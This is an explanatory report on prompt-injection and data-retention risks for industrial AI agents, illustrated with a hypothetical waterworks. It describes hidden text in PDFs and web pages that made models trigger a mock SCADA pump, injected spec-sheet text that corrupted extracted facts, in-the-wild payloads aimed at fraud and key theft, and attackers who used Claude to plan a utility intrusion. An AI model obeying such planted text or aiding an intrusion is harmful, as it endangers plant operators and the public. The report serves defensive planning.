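# Prompt injection, data leakage and reliance on outside model providers in industrial AI agents

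## How language models came into industrial decisions

An industrial AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can fetch plant data, draft a work order or change how a machine runs. By 2026 the large suppliers of control systems, including Siemens, Honeywell and Emerson, were selling such agents or testing them at customers' sites. Buying one is a security decision as well as an engineering one, because a model may follow instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads, and it often runs on another company's computers. Office chatbots carry the same risks, but in a plant the model's output can also operate physical equipment, such as by opening a valve.

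### A waterworks and its computers

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike the office IT that handles email and invoices. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes in OT the control systems of factories and utilities, as well as building controls, transport systems and door-access systems.

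An imaginary waterworks supplies a town of 80,000. It pumps water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine to kill microbes and stores the treated water in a covered tank above the town. A sensor measures the chlorine left in the treated water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and adjusts the speed of the dosing pump to keep the chlorine at a target value, called the setpoint. Operators in a control room use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor flows, tank level and alarms, and can also use it to change the setpoint or stop a pump. A separate hard-wired device cuts power to the dosing pump if the chlorine exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of commands from the PLC or operators. This device is part of functional safety, the protection of people and property from physical harm, usually by independent systems that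 force equipment into a safe state.

Engineers describe such a site in layers called the Purdue levels. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight partner agencies in December 2025.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At the waterworks |
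|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the dosing pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | SCADA screens in the control room |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Work orders, purchasing, email, suppliers' manuals |

The upper and lower layers were once largely separate. According to NIST, early OT ran in isolation on specialised hardware with its own protocols. Companies then lost much of that isolation by connecting OT to their business systems and opening it to remote access. At the waterworks, for example, readings now travel from the historian to the office network because managers want pumping costs in their monthly report.

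For OT, NIST ranks safety first, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality, because the logic in these machines acts directly on the physical world. A thief who copies a month of flow readings does the town no immediate harm. If the pumps stop, the tank eventually runs dry, and if someone alters the chlorine setpoint, people may drink wrongly dosed water. NIST's list of possible incidents includes unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, as well as false information that leads operators to take the wrong action, so an agent that only gives advice can still do damage. Confidentiality still matters because, as CISA warns, network diagrams, logic diagrams and asset inventories have lasting value to an attacker.

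### How an agent works

Industrial plants already used other kinds of AI. CISA describes predictive models that check SCADA or historian data for early signs of equipment failure, and some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models. These models typically take measurements as input and output a number or a label.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far; software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, point out that nothing in this procedure enforces the laws of physics. A model can therefore produce a generating schedule that reads fluently but would overload a power line.

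An agent runs a language model in a loop. Suppose an operator at the waterworks asks why chlorine use has risen since Monday. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the utility's standing instructions, the operator's question and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the model outputs a tool call requesting seven days of dosing-pump readings from the historian. The model has no connection to the historian, so ordinary software runs the query and appends the result to the context.

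The model then runs again on the longer text. It calls a search of the work orders, which returns a note that a contractor replaced the chlorine sensor on Monday. On the next run, the model may answer that the new sensor probably reads low, so the PLC is adding too much chlorine. Or it may make another tool call that lowers the setpoint.

What an agent can do to a plant therefore depends on the tools its builders attach. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a research agent that assesses requests to connect new equipment to a power grid. It has eleven tools, including one that calculates voltages across the network. Each tool has a written specification of the arguments it needs, which for an assessment include the connection point, the capacity and the type of resource. Any model that produces requests in the same format can use the tools, so a supplier can replace the model without changing the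 rest of the agent.

In this loop, the model receives the utility's rules, the operator's question and the contractor's note as one sequence of tokens. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes separating instructions from data in that form as an unresolved problem. Anyone who can write the note can attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

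A language model's numbers need checking even when there is no attacker. In the design by Rojas and colleagues, the model interprets the request and chooses tools, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a verification step checks the result against physical limits before the operator sees it. When they tested this approach on scheduling electric-car charging, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as an agent that called a solver. Another of their agents also used tools but repaired only 17 of 39 network cases involving the loss of equipment.

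### Advising, preparing and acting alone

An agent can take part in a decision at three levels. At the waterworks, it can advise the operator that the new sensor probably reads low and leave the operator to decide and act. It can prepare an action for approval by filling in a new setpoint, which goes to the PLC once the operator confirms it. Or it can act alone, and the operator finds the change in the log.

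CISA draws a similar line between passive and active systems. It suggests that plants route a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. It urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Human approval guards against such problems only if the operator checks each recommendation. Rafy notes that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, a tendency to accept the system's output. An operator who has approved two hundred sensible setpoints may well check the next one less carefully.

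### What plants use in 2026

According to CISA, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the OT network. At the waterworks, that would be an assistant on the office network that can read last night's copy of the historian but has no connection to the pumps. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can make up plausible information.

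Some products on the market fit that description. Siemens (2026) introduced Intelligence Center X in June, which connects agents with company and product data. Other products work closer to the equipment but still only give advice. Emerson (2025) built its Virtual Advisor into Ovation, a control system for power and water plants. Siemens uses a production assistant in its own factory in Bad Neustadt to turn scattered data into usable information for staff.

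The Eigen Engineering Agent, which Siemens (2026) announced in April was commercially available, does more of the job itself. It writes PLC code, lays out operator screens and configures devices, then checks its output against the project's requirements and hands the work to an engineer for review. Siemens reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot, including Prism Systems in the United States, CASMT in China and the metals-equipment maker ANDRITZ Metals. It also claims that the agent completes workflows two to five times faster than manual methods. In terms of involvement, this is preparation for approval, but the engineer reviews the code only once, at a desk, and that review has to suffice for code the PLC may run for years.

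*Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Forge Cognition, software that Honeywell launched in October to manage the heating, cooling, security and power of buildings. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell has so far kept the autonomous mode switched off. "We have not opened up an autonomy right now," said Suresh Venkatarayalu, the company's chief technology officer, who expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three years.

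The trial took place at Nvidia's headquarters and covered about 900 pieces of equipment. One task was to sort alarms. Venkatarayalu said that 90% to 95% of alarms in the building's security and access system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift spent their time clearing them. Honeywell took Nemotron, a downloadable Nvidia model, and trained it further on its own engineering knowledge. Operators could open each alarm the system had classified and mark whether they agreed. Honeywell claims up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. The figure of nearly 10% for energy savings is weaker evidence because it counts savings the companies have identified but not yet made.

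Earlier that month, Venkatarayalu had given a reason for holding back. Customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, he said, while frontier models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*). Taken literally, customers would accept one error per million decisions, and the models could make 150,000. These are an executive's round numbers, but they help explain why a supplier would want an operator between the model and the machine.

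Several widely publicised systems were still announcements or prototypes when their makers described them. In July, Emerson (2026) presented five agents for Ovation that were due that autumn. They diagnose faults and act only with human approval. Emerson plans 28 more, and does not name the customers behind the early successes it describes. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company was also adding agent features to its chemical process software.

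The strongest claims concern a petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reported in January that the operator, Borouge, had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations there. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions in the control room. A Honeywell executive said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, Honeywell calls the Ruwais work a proof of concept, puts commercial release in the third quarter of 2026 and does not specify whether the AI models are language models. None of these suppliers documents a language-model agent that controls industrial equipment on its own in routine service.

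Researchers have gone further, mostly in simulators. Rafy compares five language-model systems for power grids and classes four as able to execute actions, including dispatch (setting how much each generator produces) and repairing overloaded networks. Only one of the four, Grid-Agent, tests its actions before carrying them out, and it does so in a sandbox built around a language model. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a model proposes which transmission lines to disconnect when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. The researchers trained the model to imitate a conventional optimiser's choices, and it answers in a restricted format that existing grid software can check.

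A survey of official deployments can also miss agents that nobody approved. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a trade-press opinion column, says that most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT, but argues that employees may have installed them on their own machines. Its scenarios are invented and it cites no recorded incidents, but an agent, like other software, normally runs with the permissions of whoever is logged in. If an engineer at the waterworks can reach SCADA from a laptop, an agent running under that engineer's account may be able to reach it too, even though the utility believes its language models stay at level 4.

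### Two questions for the waterworks

Before managers choose a product, they need to know who can influence the agent's decisions, including some people who have never had permission to change a setpoint. The operator can influence them, and so can a contractor who wrote a note about a sensor, a supplier whose manual the agent looks up, anyone able to falsify a reading, and the company that trained the model.

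They also need to know who can see the information the agent receives. Every pass through the loop sends the context to wherever the model runs. In the chlorine example, that context includes a week of pump readings and a report that a sensor may be faulty. If the utility uses an external model API, an interface for sending queries to a model that another company runs, this data leaves the site. Rojas and colleagues recommend models that a utility can download and run locally when operational data may not leave its network, though a local model would still receive the contractor's note.

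## Tracing how outside text can steer an industrial agent

The contractor who replaced the chlorine sensor has no SCADA login and no authority over the dosing pump, but can type a note into a work order that the agent will later read. Whether such a note could change the chlorine setpoint depends on how the agent's language model treats the text it receives and which tools the agent has.

### One sequence of tokens

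The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that the comparison misleads developers. Developers could fix SQL injection at its root because a database engine handles commands and stored data differently. With parameterised queries, the engine never interprets a visitor's text as a command. But nothing in a language model's calculation of the next token marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as material to read.

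Agent builders label the parts of the context, for instance with a marker before each tool result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, that the model still processes the labelled text as one sequence, so a tool result can imitate a message from the operator. They attribute this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has in predicting the next one. Injected text can shift weight away from the developer's instructions.

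Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions and by marking outside text more clearly. David C doubts that such measures will ever end the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The waterworks agent fits this description if it can send a new setpoint to the PLC, because the contractor cannot. On this view, the utility should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

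Telling the agent to ignore everything it reads would not help, because it needs that text to do its work. In the chlorine example, the right answer came from the contractor's note. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent, meaning that the agent may decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. They found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress outside text, but fail on tasks that need it.

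### Direct injection, indirect injection and other causes of a wrong setpoint

In direct injection, the attacker enters text straight into the model's input, for example by typing to the agent at an unattended control-room screen. In indirect injection, the text arrives in material the agent reads. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses as examples. An indirect attacker needs no access to the agent and may never learn which model the plant uses.

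According to the same paper, the text can change which tool the model selects, the values it fills in, or how it interprets earlier results. At the waterworks, the agent might call the setpoint tool when the operator only asked a question, or call the right tool with the wrong number. It might also fetch the correct chlorine readings and then dismiss them as faulty. This last case would be the hardest for an engineer to spot in the log, since every tool call would look normal.

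Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, 20 of which deal with indirect injection. Thirty of the 37 cover attacks that corrupt what the system does, while only four are about extracting confidential information. This emphasis on corrupting behavior matches a plant's priorities, although it partly reflects what researchers chose to study.

An injection can happen without an attacker. *Notes from Underground*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, repeats a definition from the software-security foundation OWASP under which either kind of injection can be accidental. For example, a pump manual might tell the technician to set the dosing rate to zero before removing the sensor. An agent that looks up the manual to answer a question about sensors could mistake this for an instruction to itself.

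Other failures can produce the same wrong setpoint without an injection. The language model may misread a unit or make up a limit. A sensor may also report a false value because it has drifted or someone has tampered with it. The agent can then reason correctly and still choose a wrong setpoint, as could the PLC, which contains no language model. A trusted calculation tool reduces arithmetic errors and a second sensor can expose a bad reading, but neither prevents an instruction in a work order from reaching the model.

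Some cases fall in between. Suppose the contractor incorrectly writes that the new sensor reads 20% low. The note contains no instruction and could also fool a human operator. Specialists may disagree about whether to call it an injection, but the utility doesn't need to settle that to list its weak points, because anyone who can write the false statement can also write an instruction.

### Listing the entry points

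To list the entry points, the utility starts with the agent's tools and records, for each one that fetches something, what text comes back, who can create or change that text, and what the agent could do after reading it. Identifying who can create or change the text takes the most work. People tend to name the department that owns a system, but the list needs everyone who can enter text into that system.

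Suppose the waterworks agent can search the historian, the work orders and a document store. It can also exchange messages with a purchasing agent, draft work orders and propose setpoints. A first version of the list might look like this.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Action it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Work orders | Maintenance staff, contractors, office staff who copy in fault reports | Proposing a new chlorine setpoint, or closing a repair that nobody finished |
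| Alarm notes | Operators on every shift, and the outside firm that set up the alarm texts | Advising the operator to ignore an alarm |
| Vendor documents | The supplier, its distributors, and whoever files the PDF after it arrives by email | Copying a wrong dosing limit into a work order |
| Retrieved procedures | Engineers with editing rights, and anyone whose account can upload to the store | Following altered steps each time the procedure comes up |
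| Messages from other agents | The other agent's builder, and everyone who can write to what that agent reads | Drafting an unnecessary order, or proposing a setpoint |

As a starting point, the right-hand column gives the action most closely related to each text. Everything the agent reads in one session enters the same context, so a sentence in a pump manual can influence how the agent uses any of its available tools. For planning, the utility should enter the most consequential of those tools in every row, which here is the setpoint proposal, even for a document unrelated to chlorine. If the agent could only search and answer questions, the worst entry would be bad advice.

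Retrieved procedures deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Wang and colleagues class the operator's and developer's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and the reference documents an agent retrieves as somewhere in between. They note that most studies treat these documents as trusted. In a plant, the stored text of a procedure may have changed since engineers approved it, so their approval is a reason to trust only the version they read.

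The last row can be much longer than it looks. The purchasing agent reads quotations and can pass on text from them in a message, so a supplier who has never dealt with the control room belongs in that row too. Wang and colleagues cite published attacks that travel through messages between agents, and others that use log files or an agent's stored memory. If the waterworks agent saves a summary of Monday's work order, an instruction in the summary could outlast the work order, so the saved notes need their own row.

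The list should allow for hostile text from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud used the prompts to combat abuse of its services and said in December that it would stop. A utility that connects an agent to an online service therefore gives the service's owner a way to send text to the agent, whatever the contract covers.

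### Two tests on a mock control system

The best-known industrial demonstration is a small one that veganmosfet, a pseudonymous blogger on OT security, described in July 2025 in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*. The blogger had downloaded a free program that connects an AI assistant to WinCC, a SCADA product from Siemens. The program uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools, and lets the assistant read and write values. The blogger had no real WinCC installation and built a simple imitation for the program to connect to.

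The user asked the assistant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to summarise an email with a PDF attached. The PDF looked like an ordinary request for a salary review, but it also contained text that a reader could not see. Claude produced a normal summary and also called the tool that writes values to the SCADA system, in order to switch on a pump. In the scenario, the engineer was tired of confirmation messages and had earlier chosen to accept all such requests, so the call did not need separate approval.

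The post opens with an illustrative story in which the pump damages several machines. The test involved no real pump and none of the interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe combinations of actions) that a real plant might have between the SCADA system and the motor. It did show that the whole chain, from a document to a write command, worked without a software bug. Veganmosfet found no fault in the connecting program, which did what its makers intended.

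This case also shows that a list of entry points is incomplete if it covers only plant documents such as work orders and manuals. Such a list would omit a salary letter, which became an entry point here because the engineer used one assistant for both email and SCADA. If the waterworks had kept the two apart, the worst result would have been a bad summary.

Four months later, the same blogger, veganmosfet, tested more models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. He or she wrote a simple agent that could fetch web pages and connected it to a mock SCADA system with four data points, one of which started a pump. When the user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page containing hidden text, all six models switched on the pump.

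The models ranged from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough to run on the blogger's Apple computer, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The same hidden text worked on all four open-weight models, the largest of which had 230 billion parameters. OpenAI's two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, each required a different text, and GPT-5 took the most effort. So the more capable models were harder to steer. Running the smallest model on local hardware did not protect it from the hidden text.

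The agent had two written safeguards. Its standing instructions told the model to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the description of the writing tool included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. Both were text in the same context as the web page, and neither stopped the command.

These results are weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed. Veganmosfet reports one success per model and does not count the failed attempts. The home-made agent had no permission checks, which commercial agents often have. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may be harder to steer. The tests show that the attack is possible with very different models, which justifies listing the entry points but not assigning each one a probability.

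### Measuring injection in industrial documents

Many plants want language models to turn suppliers' paperwork into standard forms. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) of Purdue University tested how easily injected text corrupts the result. They chose six jobs: product data records, hazard summaries from chemical safety sheets, maintenance work orders, suppliers' quotations, quality inspections and customs classification. At least two of these would be familiar at the waterworks, which receives a safety sheet with its chlorine and writes work orders from technicians' notes.

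Real documents of this kind are often confidential, so the team had language models write five for each job and then corrected them by hand. Each test gave one of five models a document, a prompt and the required output format. The injected text was either in the document, as in indirect injection, or at the end of the prompt. It pursued one of five aims:

- overriding part of the original task;
- leaving out information that belonged in the form;
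- replacing a true fact with a false one;
- breaking the required format;
- revealing something the form should not contain.

A program then searched each output for signs that the attack had worked.

Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. This average depends heavily on which models the team tested. The success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% for Mistral-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. The first three are open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other two run on their developers' computers. Watson and colleagues suggest that the difference could justify paying more for an established provider. However, the open-weight models were also small and, by late 2026, old, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of size or age. A plant could also run a much larger open-weight model on its own computers.

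The aim of the attack mattered more than the type of document. Replacing a fact was the most effective attack in every job, with success rates from 74% for quotations to 97% for maintenance work orders. It worked every time on GPT-4o. Even Claude, which never followed an override, produced the false fact in 45% of attempts. The researchers suggest this may be because a request to correct a piece of information looks like normal use, whereas an order to abandon the task does not. At a utility, a work order with one wrong number looks like any other, so the person approving it has little reason to question it.

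Results for omissions varied most, from 27% in maintenance work orders to 78% in quality inspections. Text at the end of the prompt succeeded in 73.2% of attempts, and text inside the document in 57.0%. The lower figure is more relevant to the contractor's note, since the contractor can write in the work order but not in the operator's prompt.

In some tests, the model noticed the attack and reported it. In one procurement form, Claude wrote that it had ignored an instruction to change the price to one cent, and it kept the true total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but printed the number in the warning. If other software forwards the completed form automatically, it will also forward the number.

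The exact percentages need careful reading. The scoring program looked for known markers, so it might have counted a warning that repeats the false fact as a successful attack. The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. It also describes three wordings for each attack, which would give 4,500 attempts instead of the 3,000 it reports. Nobody reviewed the forms before scoring, whereas an engineer at a plant might. These problems alone are unlikely to explain the large gaps between models and between aims, but a utility should not treat 65.1% as an estimate of its own risk.

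### What attackers are doing outside the laboratory

Injected text is already common on the public web, though most of it is crude. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injected text, used the company's Gemini model to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. Many of the texts were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests that AI agents stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. The researchers thought the deletion example they examined was unlikely to succeed.

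The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase may be from a low base. The archive also leaves out most social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study from the same month, confirmed cases on thousands of pages and found that most came from a fairly small set of templates, which suggests that people are copying methods others have written.

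Some of the aims are criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found live examples meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal access keys for online services. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the shared templates as a sign of organised tooling.

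In July 2026, Proofpoint described tools sold on underground forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. An invitation can enter a calendar before its owner accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it without anyone clicking on anything. When Proofpoint's researchers checked one of the PDFs on VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners, none flagged it. A waterworks that scans its suppliers' manuals for viruses would probably let such a file through.

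Still, Proofpoint notes that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation, and that few attacks have been seen in use. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The tools it describes target office data such as spreadsheets and passwords, and it mentions none made for industrial equipment.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm a prompt injection against a working plant. The simplest explanation is that few plants have an agent that can act on equipment, so attackers have had few targets. But a successful attack might also go unrecognised. The command would come from the agent's own account, with valid permission, and would look like a model error to anyone who had not kept the text the model received. David C advises organisations to consider logging the model's full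 input and output along with its tool calls. Without these records, a utility that finds a strange setpoint may be unable to tell whether a contractor's note caused it.

### Attackers who use AI as their own tool

News reports about AI and industrial attacks often concern attackers who use AI as a tool, rather than prompt injection against an industrial agent. In August 2026, five US agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring software and can read and write the memory of these controllers. The attackers looked for poorly protected PLCs reachable from the internet, and water was among the sectors they targeted most. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes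 the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

*AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from an intrusion into a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. Most of the files were malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to build and deploy tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models for analytical work. According to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Claude also identified an interface to the utility's OT systems and recommended guessing its password. Two automated attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

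In both cases, the attackers operated the models themselves and gave them instructions openly. Neither attack depended on the victim having an AI agent, so the incidents provide little evidence about how likely prompt injection is. Deciding against an agent would not protect the waterworks from AI-assisted attacks. With or without one, its PLC needs current software, a non-default password and no connection to the internet.

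## Finding out what model queries reveal and who can see them

Even without an attack, an agent sends plant information off site if its model runs on another company's computers. Suppose the waterworks' agent checks the plant every five minutes. Software on the office network compiles a summary of 3,000 tokens and sends it to an external model API, which returns a few lines of advice. That makes 288 queries and 864,000 tokens a day. A provider that keeps each query for 30 days would hold about 26 million tokens from the waterworks at any time.

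These figures are invented, and a real agent would probably send more. If the model requests two more readings, one at a time, before it answers, the agent sends the summary off the site three times.

The information could reach the wrong people in four ways. The provider might keep it longer than the utility expects, or train a model on it. A thief or a court might obtain it from the provider or an intermediary. Staff might paste plant data into an unapproved tool. The agent might also copy part of its context into a tool call to an outside party.

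### What a summary reveals

Suppose 900 of the 3,000 tokens describe the plant: the model of each PLC, the names of the pumps and valves, the alarm limits and the pumps' starting order. Another 1,800 are readings, and the remaining 300 are operators' notes.

The first 900 tokens are what CISA calls engineering configuration data, a category that also includes network diagrams, logic diagrams, schematics and safety information. This data changes slowly. The waterworks may run the same PLC for fifteen years, so a description leaked this winter could still help an attacker long after the utility changes its model provider. A list of who owns which controller model would have saved time for the attackers who searched the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers in 2026.

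CISA calls measurements such as pressures, temperatures and flow rates ephemeral data. A single flow reading from a town's water system is almost useless to an outsider, but a month of readings shows when the town uses the least water, how low the tank gets on a hot afternoon and how long the supply would last if the pumps stopped. In a chemical plant, the temperatures and the length of each step may amount to the recipe, and a competitor could estimate output from the number of batches. CISA also warns that a model trained on such data may retain traces of it for longer than the readings would otherwise have lasted.

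Alarm limits and readings are more useful together, because the limits show how far a value can move before anyone notices and the readings show how close it normally comes to them. Operators' notes can also reveal names, phone numbers and which sensors are currently unreliable.

The agent's tool descriptions also go to the model with each query, and people who review the summary may forget them. If the setpoint tool's definition lists every valve by name, it is a small asset inventory. Providers may also handle these definitions under different rules from the messages. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company caches some definitions separately for up to 24 hours after their last use, and tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them. A utility could apply the same rule to its valve names.

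### From the historian to the model and back

The data first has to leave the OT network. CISA recommends pushing it out to where the AI system can use it, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the OT network. At the waterworks, the historian copies its readings to a database on the office network. This helps protect the pumps but doesn't keep the copied readings confidential.

The software that connects the database to the model typically logs each query and answer. The utility's IT staff and any contractor who maintains the software can read this log. The utility needs it to investigate a suspected prompt injection, but it may well outlast the provider's copy. For example, Anthropic offers organisations an interface for auditing their staff's use of its products, and the transcripts it captures from desktop tools such as Claude Code stay there for six years by default. If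 the utility buys its agent from a control-system supplier, the query may also pass through the supplier's cloud, which could keep its own log.

Encryption hides the readings in a query as it crosses the internet, but someone watching the connection can still see where the traffic goes, when, and roughly how much there is. The query is decrypted when it reaches the provider's service, and a subcontractor may handle that step. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare, which decrypts them within the chosen region.

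Choosing a region may determine where the utility's data is stored but not where it is processed. For instance, OpenAI will store a customer's content in the United Kingdom but may process it elsewhere. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, keeps stored data in the region the customer chose, but under its "Global" option it may process a prompt in any region where the model runs. CISA adds that companies based abroad have to obey their own governments, whose directions may conflict with the utility's interests.

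While a query is being processed, it is in the memory of the provider's machines. Successive queries often begin with the same text, so providers save the intermediate results of processing that text and reuse them. OpenAI may store these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a cache with the same limit, on by default for Google's Gemini models. For some models, the cache is also written to durable storage when memory runs out. Customers can turn off the durable storage alone or the whole cache.

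The agent may pass part of the query to other services before it answers. If it searches the web for a pump's fault code, the query reveals to the search service which pump the utility owns. Google Cloud keeps such search queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. Developers can also reach Gemini through a separate service, the Gemini API. When an agent uses Google Search through that API, Google stores the prompt, the supporting context and the output for 30 days (*Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, 2026). If the agent calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention policy applies.

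The answer returns by the same path, and the connecting software writes it to the log beside the query.

### What providers keep

OpenAI has not trained on API content by default since March 2023. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft make similar commitments to paying business customers. These commitments do not stop providers from storing queries, which they do mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI's logs for this purpose may contain full prompts and responses, and the company normally keeps them for up to 30 days.

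The developer's choice of features can matter more than the 30-day limit. OpenAI's Responses API stores a second copy for at least 30 days by default, and its Conversations feature keeps content until the customer deletes it. If a developer at the waterworks added every summary to one stored conversation and never deleted it, OpenAI would hold about 315 million tokens after a year.

Anthropic writes in one place that it does not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it writes that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Both could be true, but the utility should plan for 30 days of retention.

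A safety flag can extend these periods. If Anthropic's automated classifiers flag a query as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A waterworks might be more likely than a bakery to have queries flagged, because questions about chlorine or weaknesses in PLCs can resemble preparation for an attack. When a user clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

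Few people should be able to read retained queries. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), only a small group of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, for example after a flag, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers use secured workstations to retrieve individual requests after a manager approves.

Buying a model through a cloud company changes who holds the copies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose traffic AWS stores, and AWS does not share the stored text with the companies that made those models. Google Cloud sets out its rules for its own and other companies' models in *Google models not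 designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The table shows the defaults in terms published during 2026 and leaves out optional features that store more.

| Service | Ordinary queries | Queries flagged as possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Anthropic API | Deleted within 30 days; kept for at least 30 days with the most capable models | Up to 2 years |
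| Microsoft, OpenAI models | No copy for automated abuse review | A sample stored for review by Microsoft staff |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | No copy for abuse detection | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | AWS staff may review them |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Cached for up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days for customers on the standard online terms |
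| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Up to 30 days | Google staff may review them |

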